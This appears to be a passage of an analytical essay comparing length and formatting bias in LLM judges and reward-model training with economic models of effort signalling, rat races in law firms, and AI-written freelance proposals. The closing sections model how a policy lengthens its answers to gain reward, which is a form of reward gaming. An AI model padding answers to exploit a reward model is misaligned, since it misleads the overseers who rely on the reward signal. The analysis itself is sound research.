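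The third experiment comes closest to testing the formula. Participants rated pictures of medieval arms and armour, and were told that the last piece had taken the smith either 15 or 110 hours. Some saw a sharp image and others a blurred one. The stated hours affected the ratings more when the image was blurred, which fits the formula, since the weight on effort should rise with $v$.

Some of these results are more secure than others. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments with online participants. They found support for the result about the paintings but not the one about the poem, and a revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records the overall outcome as mixed. They did not retest the armour experiment, whose result best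 fits the formula.

The size of the effect may depend on what people think good work requires. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) introduced some participants to the idea that good art takes effort and others to the idea that it takes talent. In a second experiment, they prompted these ideas more subtly, by asking first about either the quality of the work or the artist's talent. In both experiments, participants inferred high quality from high effort only when they had been prompted to think that good art takes effort.

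If the same holds for people who compare chatbot answers, the weight they put on length can change, and a form that asks about thoroughness before correctness might raise it. That is a guess, because these experiments concerned art, and participants learned about the effort separately from the work. In a chatbot's answer, length is part of the work itself, and a reader can value the extra detail without thinking about effort.

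### How managers read hours

Office workers draw conclusions about colleagues merely from seeing them at work. In *How passive 'face time' affects perceptions of employees*, Elsbach, Cable and Sherman (2010) interviewed office professionals, who saw colleagues present during normal hours as dependable and those present outside normal hours as committed.

*Why Showing Your Face at Work Matters* (Elsbach and Cable, 2012) describes experiments in which managers from a dozen industries read descriptions of employees and later tried to recall which traits the descriptions had listed. When a manager remembered reading "committed" in a description that mentioned only late hours, the researchers counted this as an unconscious inference. Managers were 25% more likely to attribute commitment or dedication to people seen at work outside normal hours, and 9% more likely to attribute dependability to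 people seen during normal hours.

Remote workers had noticed the pattern. In the same research, 83% sent regular status reports, and 20% sent emails or voice messages early or late in the day. One explained that the boss's voicemail system recorded when each message arrived.

According to the formula, a manager who has good information about output should care less about hours. Solinas and Buechel (2021) tested something close to this in *The "Detachment Paradox"*. Participants evaluated a worker who either left work devices at home over the weekend or took them along. They expected the worker who disconnected to be more productive on Monday, but evaluated that worker less favourably. Information about the worker's performance didn't remove the penalty.

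*New Article in OBHDP*, in the journal's newsletter, summarises 16 studies completed by 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that in some of them, managers compared employees with the same performance reviews and still preferred to promote the one who hadn't set an out-of-office reply, even when neither had worked over the weekend.

This doesn't refute the formula, because a review describes past output, while a promotion is partly a prediction of future commitment. The managers took disconnecting as a sign that the employee's priorities lay elsewhere. When the researchers reminded managers of a company policy that helped staff disconnect, the penalty disappeared, according to the Program on Negotiation's *Dealing with Difficult Employees—or Burnout?* This supports the same reading, since an absence that follows company policy reveals little about the person. The distinction matters for the comparison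 with reward models because a reward model scores a finished answer and has no future commitment to predict.

#### Consultants who only seemed to work 80 hours

Managers often don't observe hours accurately either. In *Embracing, Passing, Revealing, and the Ideal Worker Image*, Reid (2015) used 115 interviews, performance evaluations and data on who left to study a consulting firm that expected near-total devotion to work. Some consultants embraced the expectation. Others worked less. Some of them told the firm, while others let colleagues assume they worked as much as everyone else, which Reid calls "passing".

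Boston University's *How Some Men in Business "Pass" as Ideal Workers* describes consultants who worked 50 to 60 hours a week while appearing to work 80. They chose local clients to avoid travel and didn't announce when they were with their families. Their reviews and promotions matched those of people who really worked 80 hours, while consultants who openly asked for lighter schedules fared worse on both. The *New York Times*, quoted in Jezebel's *Study Finds Men Are Excellent at Looking Busy*, reported that 31% of the men and 11% of the women whose records Reid examined passed as 80-hour workers.

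Sarah Green Carmichael writes, in a passage reprinted in Dystopian Present's *The Research Is Clear*, that Reid found no evidence that the consultants who openly worked less also accomplished less. This doesn't prove that the extra hours were useless. The study covered a single firm, and the firm's reviews explicitly valued commitment and availability, so equal reviews don't show equal output. The study is stronger evidence about what the firm rewarded. Two consultants could work very different hours and receive the same credit as long as they looked equally devoted, because the firm rewarded the appearance of long hours, which it took as a sign of commitment.

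### Do language models share the preference?

Language models now often judge responses, both in benchmarks and to produce preference data for training. If they also favor longer responses, replacing human raters with them won't remove the length bias.

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges, including several released that spring. They used MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with expert human judgments, and correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every model. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023, but warn against generalising from one set of instructions. They also switched off the reasoning that some of these models normally do before answering.

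In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models on 50 pairs of answers. Each pair contained an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long, which was meant to add no new facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always picks the longer answer. Soumik used the same measure to compare answers with and without markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. All five models were among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested.

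| Judge | Preference for the padded answer (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.0035 |

The difference probably comes from the tests. Answers in MT-Bench vary in quality as well as length, so a preference for padding could go unnoticed if the longer answers were slightly worse in other ways. Soumik's pairs isolate length better, but there are few of them. GPT-4o's −0.04 amounts to two verdicts out of 50, and Claude's −0.12 to six. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, so the two Gemini judges may have favored them.

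The judges responded to more than length. On 25 further pairs, Soumik compared a complete answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length, and all five models picked the complete one at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore recognise when length was useful without favouring padding.

Formatting produced a larger bias than length in four of the five models. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o was close, at 53%, while the other four models chose markdown in 73% to 97% of cases. Two annotators are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap suggests that these four models rely on formatting as a shortcut more than people do.

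The same comparison for length gives a smaller difference. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) had people and language models score answers to questions about software code. The models' scores rose slightly relative to the human scores as answers got longer, with a correlation of 0.18, so length accounts for about 3% of the variation in the gap between them. The trend wasn't steady, since the models gave lower scores than people at every length but the gap was smallest for answers of medium length.

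The preference also extends beyond text. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found significant verbosity bias in models that judge recorded speech.

Telling a judge to ignore length may help only with the kind of length the instruction mentions. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) instructed two models to ignore the length of the conversation when comparing simulated interviews. Both slightly favoured shorter interviews, but more strongly favoured interviews with longer turns.

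## The rat race in labour economics

Associates at a law firm know that partners look at their hours, so they have a good reason to work longer just to impress the partners. The formula for weighting effort left out this incentive. In a rat race, associates work too much even though partners continue to rely on hours and draw correct conclusions from them.

### From the assembly line to the law firm

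In *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, Akerlof (1976) explained the idea with an assembly line. Everyone on a line works at the same speed. The firm can't tell who contributed what, so it pays each worker the line's average output. Able workers on a slow line therefore share their output with less able ones. Everyone finds a fast line unpleasant, but less able workers mind it most and stay away. Able workers end up choosing a faster line than they would like so that they can work with other able workers. The name comes from rats racing for cheese. A faster rat is more likely to get the cheese, but running faster doesn't produce more of it.

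Stiglitz (1987), in *The Causes and Consequences of The Dependence of Quality on Price*, groups the rat race with other cases in which people's choices reveal something about them, such as which job Akerlof's workers apply for and how much cover insurance customers buy. Van Boxtel (2023), in *The Rat Race Revisited*, applies the same reading to consulting, investment banking and law, where firms screen workers with a burdensome task and the contract a worker accepts reveals their type.

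Landers and colleagues adapted the model to law firms, which they treat as teams. In the summary in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017), everyone can see what the team produces but not what each lawyer contributed. Partners pay associates a fixed salary and split the remaining profit equally. At the end of their time as associates, lawyers bid to buy retiring partners' shares in the partnership. Lawyers differ in how much they mind long hours, and this is private information.

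Equal sharing makes a taste for work valuable to the firm. In a partnership of ten, a partner whose extra hour brings in $500 keeps only $50. Partners therefore work less than would be efficient, and those who dislike long hours cut back the most, which lowers their colleagues' income. This gives the firm a reason to promote people who don't mind the hours. Retiring partners have another reason to do so, since they can then sell their shares to more productive lawyers.

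In equilibrium, firms offer different combinations of hours and pay, and lawyers who dislike work to the same degree choose the same firms. Associates at every firm work more than the efficient number of hours. The model makes an important simplification by assuming that every associate becomes a partner and that nobody changes firms or leaves the profession.

### A worked example

A small example shows where the extra hours come from. Suppose some associates are committed and others are not. An associate who works $h$ hours, in some convenient unit, produces $h$. The lost leisure and fatigue are equivalent to losing $h^2/4$ in pay for a committed associate and $h^2/2$ for the others. Associates earn what they produce, plus a bonus of 3, representing the value of a partnership, if the partners believe they are committed.

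Work is efficient until one more hour costs as much as it produces. The cost of one more hour is $h/2$ for the committed type, which reaches 1 at $h = 2$, and $h$ for the other type, which reaches 1 at $h = 1$. If partners could see who was committed, the committed type would work 2 hours and end up with $2 + 3 - 1 = 4$. The other type would work 1 hour and end up with $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

Now suppose that partners can see only hours. If they paid the bonus to anyone who worked 2 hours, the other type would work 2 hours as well and end up with $2 + 3 - 2 = 3$ instead of 0.5. To keep the other type out, partners have to ask for enough hours to make imitation pointless:

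$$h + 3 - \frac{h^2}{2} \le \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{which means} \quad (h-1)^2 \ge 6, \quad \text{or} \quad h \ge 1 + \sqrt{6} \approx 3.45.$$

A committed associate who works that much ends up with $3.449 + 3 - 2.975 = 3.474$. That is less than 4, but more than the 1 they would get by working 2 hours, which is the best they can do without the bonus. So the committed type works 3.45 hours, the other type works 1, and the partners can tell them apart perfectly.

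The committed type loses about 0.53, which nobody gains, because the extra 1.45 hours produce 1.45 in output but add about 1.97 in disutility for the associate. The other type is as well off as it would be if partners could see commitment directly.

Partners could also ask for more than 3.45 hours, since the committed type would accept any requirement below $2 + \sqrt{12}$, or about 5.46, to get the bonus. But a firm that asked for 4 hours would lose its committed associates to a firm that asked for 3.5, so competition pushes the requirement down to the lowest level that still keeps imitators out.

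How much they overwork depends on the bonus $B$. The hours needed are $1 + \sqrt{2B}$ or 2, whichever is larger.

| Bonus for being taken for committed | Hours of the committed type | Loss to the committed type | Loss as a share of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 3.45 | 0.53 | 18% |
| 6 | 4.46 | 1.52 | 25% |

A bonus of 0.5 or less causes no waste, because the other type wouldn't work 2 hours to get it. As the bonus grows very large, the share of it that is lost approaches one half. To keep imitators out, the hours must be burdensome enough to cancel out the whole bonus for them, and very long hours are about half as burdensome for the committed type.

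#### Why firms don't just stop looking at hours

If 90% of associates are committed and the firm pays everyone the average bonus of 2.7 regardless of hours, everyone works efficient hours. The committed end up with $1 + 2.7 = 3.7$ and the others with $0.5 + 2.7 = 3.2$, so both types are better off than in the rat race. In this example, both are better off whenever more than about 82% of associates are committed.

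But a rival firm can offer the full bonus of 3 to anyone who works 2 hours. Committed associates would end up with 4 there, so they leave. The others would end up with only 3, so they stay. The first firm is then paying a bonus of 2.7 to people who are worth none of it. Once it stops paying the bonus, the others have a reason to follow the committed associates to the rival firm, which then has to raise its hours to keep them out. The rat race returns even though each firm has acted sensibly.

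### What the result depends on

The example works only under certain conditions, and changing the numbers shows what happens without them.

1. Types are hidden. If partners could see commitment, they would pay for it directly, and nobody would work more than 2 hours to prove it.
2. The evaluator can observe the input. Hours that nobody sees can't earn the bonus. The consultants in Reid's study who passed as ideal workers had found a way around this condition.
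3. The signal costs the better type less, which is the condition called single crossing. If an hour cost both types $h^2/2$, any requirement that deterred the other type would deter the committed type too. A very large difference in cost also ends the race. If hours cost the committed type only $h^2/8$, they would choose to work 4 hours anyway, and nobody would imitate them.
4. There are rivals with whom the evaluator could confuse the better type. If partners knew that everyone was committed, 2 hours would be enough.
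5. The evaluator's beliefs are correct in equilibrium. Partners who see 3.45 hours conclude that the associate is committed, and they are right. If they kept paying the bonus for 2 hours while the other type worked 2 hours to get it, they would be wrong again and again. That would be a firm whose employees are gaming it, and the remedy would be for the partners to learn from their mistakes. In a rat race they have nothing to learn.

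The fourth condition is easy to satisfy. The calculation of 3.45 hours didn't use the number of associates of each type, so one uncommitted associate in a thousand would be enough to start the race. Frankel and Kartik (2026) point out the same discontinuity in a more general model in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* The waste is zero if everyone's type is known, but otherwise it doesn't depend on how common each type is, as long as every type remains possible.

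The fifth condition distinguishes a rat race from deception, because associates who work late in a rat race aren't trying to look better than they are.

### Education, careers and tournaments

In several other economic models, people work hard to influence what others think of them. These models are easy to confuse with the rat race, but they attribute the effort to different causes and sometimes predict that people will work too little.

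#### Education as a signal

The model most similar to Akerlof's rat race is Spence's 1973 model of education, in which able people stay in school longer to show employers that they are able. In both models, workers know their own ability but employers don't. Stiglitz makes the same assumption in a paper on screening and education and, like Akerlof, uses an assembly line.

In Spence's model, people choose their education and employers then interpret it, while in the rat race firms move first, offering jobs with set hours. In the simplest version of Spence's model, education produces nothing, so all of it is waste, whereas hours at a law firm produce legal work and are wasteful only beyond the efficient number.

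#### Career concerns

In Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), nobody has private information about talent. A manager's output in a year is the sum of talent, effort and luck:

$$y_t = \theta + a_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Employers see only a manager's total output, and the manager knows no more about their own talent than employers do. Employers set each year's pay in advance, equal to the output they expect. The manager's only reason to make an effort is that good output this year makes them look more talented, which raises their pay in later years.

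Suppose that a career lasts four years, talent and luck have the same variance, effort costs $a^2/2$, and the manager values future pay as much as present pay. Efficient effort is then 1 in every year. An extra unit of output in the first year raises pay by 1/2 in the second year, 1/3 in the third and 1/4 in the fourth, because each year's results count for less as the record grows. First-year effort equals the sum of these raises, 1.08. By the same reasoning, effort is 0.58 in the second year, 0.25 in the third and 0 in the last.

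The market can do this calculation too. It expects an effort of 1.08 and subtracts it from first-year output before judging talent, so the effort doesn't make the manager look more talented. But a manager who made no effort in the first year would save 0.59 in effort costs and lose 1.17 in later pay, because the market would still subtract the 1.08 and attribute the poor result to a lack of talent.

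Holmström compares this trap to a rat race, but in his model effort is equally burdensome for all managers, whatever their talent, and they learn about their talent only as the market does. Managers may also work too little overall. In the example, their effort is slightly too high in the first year and much too low afterwards. If talent changes over time and the market's uncertainty about it has settled at a steady level, effort never exceeds the efficient amount. Overwork arises early in a career, when uncertainty about talent is greatest, or where pay rises steeply with perceived talent. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper, but the results stay qualitatively the same.

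#### Tournaments

In a tournament, a firm awards a fixed number of partnerships to the associates who rank highest. Associates work hard because it improves their chances, even if everyone knows they are equally able.

In the Tullock contest, a standard model of competition for a prize, each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If $N$ identical contestants have a constant cost per unit of effort, their combined effort costs $(N-1)/N$ of the prize, which is half with two contestants and 90% with ten. In the rat race, by contrast, every associate who works 3.45 hours gets the bonus, regardless of how many others do.

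Associates at a real law firm may know their own taste for work, be unsure of their talent and also compete for a limited number of places. An observer can't tell from long hours alone which of these is causing them.

### How much a signal wastes

Frankel and Kartik calculated how much of the benefit of being recognised is lost to the cost of the signal. Their model has a continuous range of types $\theta$ instead of two. A person whom others believe to be type $\hat\theta$ receives $s\hat\theta^{\beta}$, where $s$ is the stakes. A signal $a$ costs type $\theta$ an amount $D(a)\,\theta^{-\sigma}$, where $D(a)$ is the signal's difficulty.

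The exponents are elasticities. If $\beta = 2$, being thought 1% better raises the reward by about 2%. If $\sigma = 1$, being 1% better lowers the cost of any given signal by about 1%. (This $\sigma$ has nothing to do with the function in the Bradley-Terry formula.) The share of the reward that the signal uses up is

$$W = \frac{\beta}{\beta + \sigma}.$$

The derivation is short. Let $A(\theta)$ be the signal that type $\theta$ sends in equilibrium. Nobody should gain by imitating someone slightly better, so the extra cost of doing so must equal the extra reward:

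$$\theta^{-\sigma}\,\frac{d}{d\theta} D\big(A(\theta)\big) = s\beta\,\theta^{\beta - 1}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $\theta^{\sigma}$ and integrating from zero gives

$$D\big(A(\theta)\big) = \frac{s\beta}{\beta+\sigma}\,\theta^{\beta+\sigma}.$$

Type $\theta$ loses this amount times $\theta^{-\sigma}$, which is $\frac{\beta}{\beta+\sigma}$ of the reward $s\theta^{\beta}$. In the usual textbook case, both elasticities are 1, so signalling uses up half of the reward.

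The result does not depend on the stakes or the difficulty. If an exam becomes harder for everyone in the same way, candidates aim for lower marks, but the effort is as burdensome for each of them as before. Waste falls only if rewards rise less steeply with perceived type, or if better types find the work easier by a wider margin.

In a signalling tournament, where types are hidden and a single prize goes to the candidate who seems best, adding candidates makes the reward rise more steeply with perceived type. If types are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\sigma = 1$, $N$ candidates waste a fraction $(N-1)/N$ of the prize's value on signalling, the same as in the simplest Tullock contest. Offering more prizes reduces the waste, but if the number of prizes stays fixed as the number of candidates grows, signalling eventually uses up almost all of the prizes' value.

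Signalling is wasteful in this sense compared with a world in which people could prove their type for free. No such world is available, so a wasteful signal can still be useful. Frankel and Kartik therefore also compare signalling with a labour market in which employers learn nothing and invest the same amount in every worker. If $\beta$ and $\sigma$ are both 2, signalling is the better arrangement only when the standard deviation of ability is larger than its mean. When people differ less than that, everyone would do better without signalling.

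The formula assumes that the signal produces nothing and that everyone would choose the lowest possible amount of it if nobody were watching. Neither assumption holds for hours at work, so the share lost in the worked example rises with the bonus, from nothing to 18% and then 25%, whereas in the formula it doesn't depend on the stakes.

### Evidence from law firms and cities

American lawyers work long hours. Boushey and Ansel (2016) found in *Overworked America* that 28.6% of people in legal occupations worked more than 45 hours a week between 2011 and 2014, compared with 4.6% in office and administrative support. A rat race is one possible reason. Another is that most salaried employees in the United States have no right to overtime pay, so their employers can ask for extra hours at no direct cost.

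Landers and colleagues looked for a rat race more directly by surveying lawyers at two large firms in big north-eastern cities. Rosenthal and Strange (2006), in *Agglomeration and Hours Worked*, call this the best test up to that time. The lawyers worked long hours, especially the young ones, and wanted to work less even if it meant earning less. Both associates and partners thought hours were crucial in deciding who would become a partner.

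Young lawyers also became less willing to say they wanted shorter hours when they learned that their peers did not want them. This fits a rat race well, since an associate who cuts back looks less committed only if the others don't cut back too. Barlevy and Neal agree that it fits but offer another explanation. Once an interviewer has mentioned that colleagues are keeping their hours, respondents may think of various ways working less could hurt their chances of promotion.

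Associates outside those two firms also want shorter hours. In ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, an unscientific survey of 2,377 associates, 84.2% said they would accept lower pay in return for a lower billable-hours requirement. Associates unhappy with their hours may have been more likely to respond.

If hours mainly identify committed associates, they should matter less once a lawyer becomes a partner. The evidence is mixed. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* reports on a survey of more than 1,700 partners in which those who brought in work and charged high rates tended to earn more, while billable hours alone did not correlate with higher pay. But in a 2012 survey cited in *Incentives for Lawyers* (2017), 90% of partners said billable hours were very or somewhat important in determining their pay.

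#### Young professionals in big cities

Rosenthal and Strange looked for rat races across all occupations, using actual hours from a 5% sample of the 1990 US census instead of opinions. Male lawyers in their thirties worked an average of 50.32 hours a week in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, and 48.26 hours in the smaller cities of Hartford, Milwaukee and Sacramento. The difference was small among lawyers in their forties.

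Professionals in general also worked longer where more people in their own occupation worked nearby. The effect was several times as large for those in their thirties as for those in their forties. Nonprofessional workers without a college degree worked fewer hours where density was higher, perhaps because there were more people to share the work.

People in big cities may work longer hours because work pays better there or because hard workers move there. To separate rivalry from these causes, the researchers counted each person's rivals, defined as people nearby of similar age and wage, and estimated how much a worker could gain by getting ahead. Where workers had nothing to gain, those with more rivals worked shorter hours. As the potential gain rose, having more rivals began to go with longer hours, much more so for young professionals than for anyone else. The results held after adding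 more than 6,000 controls for particular occupations in particular cities.

In the largest cities, rivals added the equivalent of at least one standard work week per year. Rosenthal and Strange call this a large effect, but one work week spread over the year is less than an hour a week, so rivalry explains only a small part of a 50-hour week. The effect also may not come from signalling. A tournament for a few good positions would also make young professionals work longer, even if they had no private information to signal.

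The comparison of the United States with Germany has the same limitation. Boushey and Ansel cite research by Bell and Freeman, who found that people work longer in occupations where pay is more unequal, and that more Americans than Germans work long hours. The rat race model predicts this, because a larger bonus requires longer hours to keep imitators out, but so does almost any model in which people work harder for bigger rewards.

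### Long hours as an audition

Barlevy and Neal explain the same long hours with a model in which none of them are wasted. In the model, neither new associates nor the firm know whether the associates would make good partners. They can only find out from the work the associates do, and more work provides more information.

Suppose that an associate handles $n$ cases. An ordinary associate produces $n$ on average and a talented one $1.5n$. Luck can raise or lower either result by up to 5, with every value in that range equally likely. With 8 cases, ordinary associates produce between 3 and 13 and talented ones between 7 and 17. A result below 7 or above 13 therefore reveals which type the associate is, and this happens 40% of the time. With 12 cases, the ranges are 7 to 17 and 13 to 23, and the chance of a result that reveals the type rises to 60%.

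Finding a talented associate is valuable because a partner's work is worth so much more. The best workload is therefore the one at which the cost of another case equals what the associate produces on it plus the value of what the firm learns:

$$c'(n) = \underbrace{1 + \pi x}_{\text{expected output}} + \underbrace{\delta\,\phi'(n)\,(\pi K_3 - K_2)}_{\text{value of the information}}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of associates with high ability, $x$ is their advantage (0.5 in the example), $\phi(n)$ is the probability of a clear answer, and $\delta$ is the weight on the future. $K_3$ is the gain from having a proven talent instead of a new associate, and $K_2$ is the gain from having an experienced associate of unknown ability instead of a new one. The last term is always positive, so associates should work more than their current output justifies. A planner who wanted the best outcome for everyone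 would choose the same long hours.

The model also explains why many firms dismiss experienced associates who don't make partner, even competent ones. Each of them holds a position the firm could use to try out someone new. When partners are much more productive than experienced associates, the chance of finding another partner is worth more than the associate's experience. The rat-race model of Landers and colleagues has no such dismissals, because everyone in it becomes a partner.

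The two accounts are hard to tell apart using survey answers. Associates in an audition would also say they would give up some pay for shorter hours, if they assumed their chances of promotion would stay the same. In fact, their chances would fall, because the firm would learn less about them.

#### What lawyers do after the audition

Barlevy and Neal therefore looked at lawyers' hours after the firm has decided whether to make them partners. Between 2007 and 2014, associates with 8 to 12 years of experience billed an average of 1,493 hours a year at $259 an hour. Lawyers with the title of counsel, a senior position that rarely leads to partnership, had similar experience but billed 1,128 hours at $304. They billed 24% fewer hours, although their hourly rate was 17% higher, and the two groups had almost the same total pay.

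A second survey followed individual lawyers who had been associates in 2002 or 2003. By 2012, those who had left the path to partnership had reduced their working week by 3.7 hours relative to those still on it (standard error 1.15). Response rates in this survey were low, and neither survey recorded what happened at the moment lawyers were promoted or left.

The drop in hours is consistent with an audition, but also with a rat race, because lawyers who are no longer candidates have nothing left to signal. The hours of lawyers who made partner are more informative. If long hours only served to show a taste for work, these lawyers should have cut back after promotion, and in the model of Landers and colleagues partners do work too little. In the survey, those who made partner worked 51.7 hours a week as young associates and 51.2 as partners. Barlevy and Neal cite this, and the fact that few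 associates are promoted, as evidence against pure signalling.

They explain the partners' hours by saying that new duties, such as finding clients, make a partner's time more valuable. A defender of the rat-race theory could agree, since hours can stay long for a new reason after the old one has gone. The survey also shows that associates' hours were a poor guide to who would make partner. Associates who later became partners had worked 51.7 hours a week, and those who later left private law firms or set up on their own had worked 49.9, while hours within each group varied by about 13 either way. Partners who relied on hours alone could not have told the two groups apart, whereas in the worked example they can.

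Both accounts can be true, because associates can know how much they mind long hours without knowing whether they would make good partners. The difference matters most for policy. A cap on hours could spare associates a pointless race, but if the hours are an audition, it would also leave firms with fewer good partners.

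## Whether reward-model training meets the conditions of a rat race

Associates in a rat race choose their hours knowing how partners will interpret them, whereas a language model in training need not plan anything. This difference does not rule out the comparison, because the worked example required only that hours respond to the bonus. The formula for the best policy shows how an answer's length responds to the reward.

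### A response without intent

Suppose the starting policy's answers to a prompt have normally distributed lengths, with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The reward model pays $b$ points per token, and everything else it rewards is unrelated to length. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by $\exp(r/t)$, apart from a constant, so the probability of length $\ell$ becomes proportional to

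$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ell-m)^2}{2s^2}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{b\,\ell}{t}\right) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\left(\ell-m-\frac{b s^2}{t}\right)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

The right-hand side follows from completing the square. It is again a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, but its mean is now

$$m + \frac{b\,s^2}{t}.$$

With $m = 200$, $s = 50$, $b = 0.002$ and $t = 0.05$, the mean length rises from 200 tokens to 300. The preference behind this rise is slight, since a hundred extra tokens add only 0.2 points, which under Bradley-Terry means that raters choose the longer answer 55% of the time.

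A normal distribution is an idealisation, since lengths can't be negative. If very long answers are more common than in a normal distribution, the policy has more of them to shift towards, so the rise is larger.

The same result follows from weighing gains against penalties, as an associate would. Raising the mean length by $d$ tokens gains $bd$ points of reward and adds a KL penalty of $t\,d^2/(2s^2)$. Another token stops being worthwhile when its gain, $b$, equals its added penalty, $t\,d/s^2$, which gives $d = bs^2/t$ again. In the example, the extra 100 tokens gain 0.2 points and add a penalty of 0.1. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the arrangement as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a rule and a follower gives the best response to it. The leader provides the reward model. The follower is the policy, whose best response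 is the formula for $\pi^*$, and neither the game nor the calculation above requires the policy to want anything.

The evaluator can also see the input, here the answer's length, more reliably than a firm can see how many hours its employees work. Some consultants in Reid's study appeared to work longer hours than they did, but an evaluator can't mistake a 200-token answer for a 400-token one.

The hidden-types condition holds in the sense that the reward model can't observe quality directly. But an associate's hours reveal something because associates know how much they mind long hours and act on it. The policy in the formula adds the same 100 tokens whether or not its answer is right. It resembles Holmström's managers, who know no more about their own talent than the market does.

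### What an extra token costs

In the worked example, partners could tell committed associates from the others because each hour of work was half as much of a burden to them. The policy's penalty for extra length, $t\,d^2/(2s^2)$, has no term for quality. If correct and wrong answers start with the same spread of lengths, the same amount of padding incurs the same penalty for both.

The spread $s$ could differ between questions, though. Suppose that on questions a policy knows well, it already writes varied answers, some with exceptions and further steps, so that $s$ is 50. On questions it knows badly, it has less to include and $s$ is 25. The KL penalty for any given increase in length is then four times as large on the second kind of question, and the same reward lengthens answers by 25 tokens instead of 100. Length would then be evidence of knowledge, as the rat-race model requires. Singhal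 and colleagues' hypothesis that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding offers some support for this.

But a policy might ramble most when it is unsure. Chen and colleagues found that the longest of a model's responses to mathematics and science questions tended to be the least accurate. If long answers are more typical of confusion than of knowledge, padding is easier when the answer is worse, and greater length indicates lower quality. The training objective does not determine whether long answers come from knowledge or confusion.

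In Frankel and Kartik's formula, a signal that becomes easier for everyone in the same proportion stays as informative as before, because everyone sends more of it. So the ease of producing tokens is not a problem in itself. The signal stops working when it becomes as easy for worse types to send as for better ones, or when everyone reaches the highest possible signal. Freelance job applications are an example.

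#### Cover letters after ChatGPT

On Freelancer.com, workers apply for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) analyses about 2.7 million applications to 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A language model scored how closely each proposal engaged with the job, from 0 to 18. Proposals copied almost unchanged from the same worker's earlier ones got no credit for tailoring. The study measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application. This time averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

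In that earlier period, workers scored higher on the proposals they spent more time on. Employers valued higher scores, and hired workers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Effort accounted for much of that link, since a tailored proposal was evidence that its writer took trouble over the work.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
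| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as one standard deviation of score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion per point of score | +1.7 points | 0.0 points |

In April 2023 the platform gave paying members a button that writes the proposal for them. Proposals written this way averaged a score of 11.9 and a length of 155 words, compared with 89 words before ChatGPT. Among these, proposals that took more time tended to score lower. Scores varied more than before, but the variation no longer reflected how much effort a worker had made.

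To estimate the value of the lost signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a signalling model to the earlier data and simulated the same market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total gains to workers and employers fell by only about 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing and the less able workers who won jobs had lower costs. A signal can therefore strongly affect who gets hired while adding little to total gains.

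Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the button itself, using 5.8 million bids from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a cover letter shared with the job post. Workers who had the button wrote letters that were on average 0.16 standard deviations more tailored than those of workers who didn't, including the many letters they wrote without using it. For letters written with the button, the estimated gain was 1.31 standard deviations.

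The gain was largest for workers whose letters had been generic. For a worker who had been one standard deviation better than average at tailoring, access to the button helped about half as much. The button thus narrowed the difference in how hard workers found it to tailor a letter, which should ruin tailoring as a signal. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks (an employer opening a private chat with the applicant) did fall by 52%. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so some of the fall may be due to other AI tools.

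A policy that pads its answers is in roughly the position of a freelancer with the button, because a summary or a list of caveats is about as easy to add to a bad answer as to a good one. But a cover letter is useful to an employer only as evidence about its writer, while an answer is the product itself. The longer reply about the deposit might contain an exception that the tenant needs. Length can therefore remain a sign of quality in answers even without single crossing, because useful content takes up space.

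### Whether a policy has rivals

Associates in the worked example worked extra hours only because partners could confuse them with rivals. The length formula has only one policy and one reward model, with no rivals, and answers still get 50% longer.

Training also lacks the competition between employers that keeps a rat race going. A law firm that ignored hours would lose its committed associates to a firm that rewarded long hours. A policy can't switch to another reward model, so a developer who lowers $b$ keeps the same policy and gets shorter answers.

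#### Answers scored against their group

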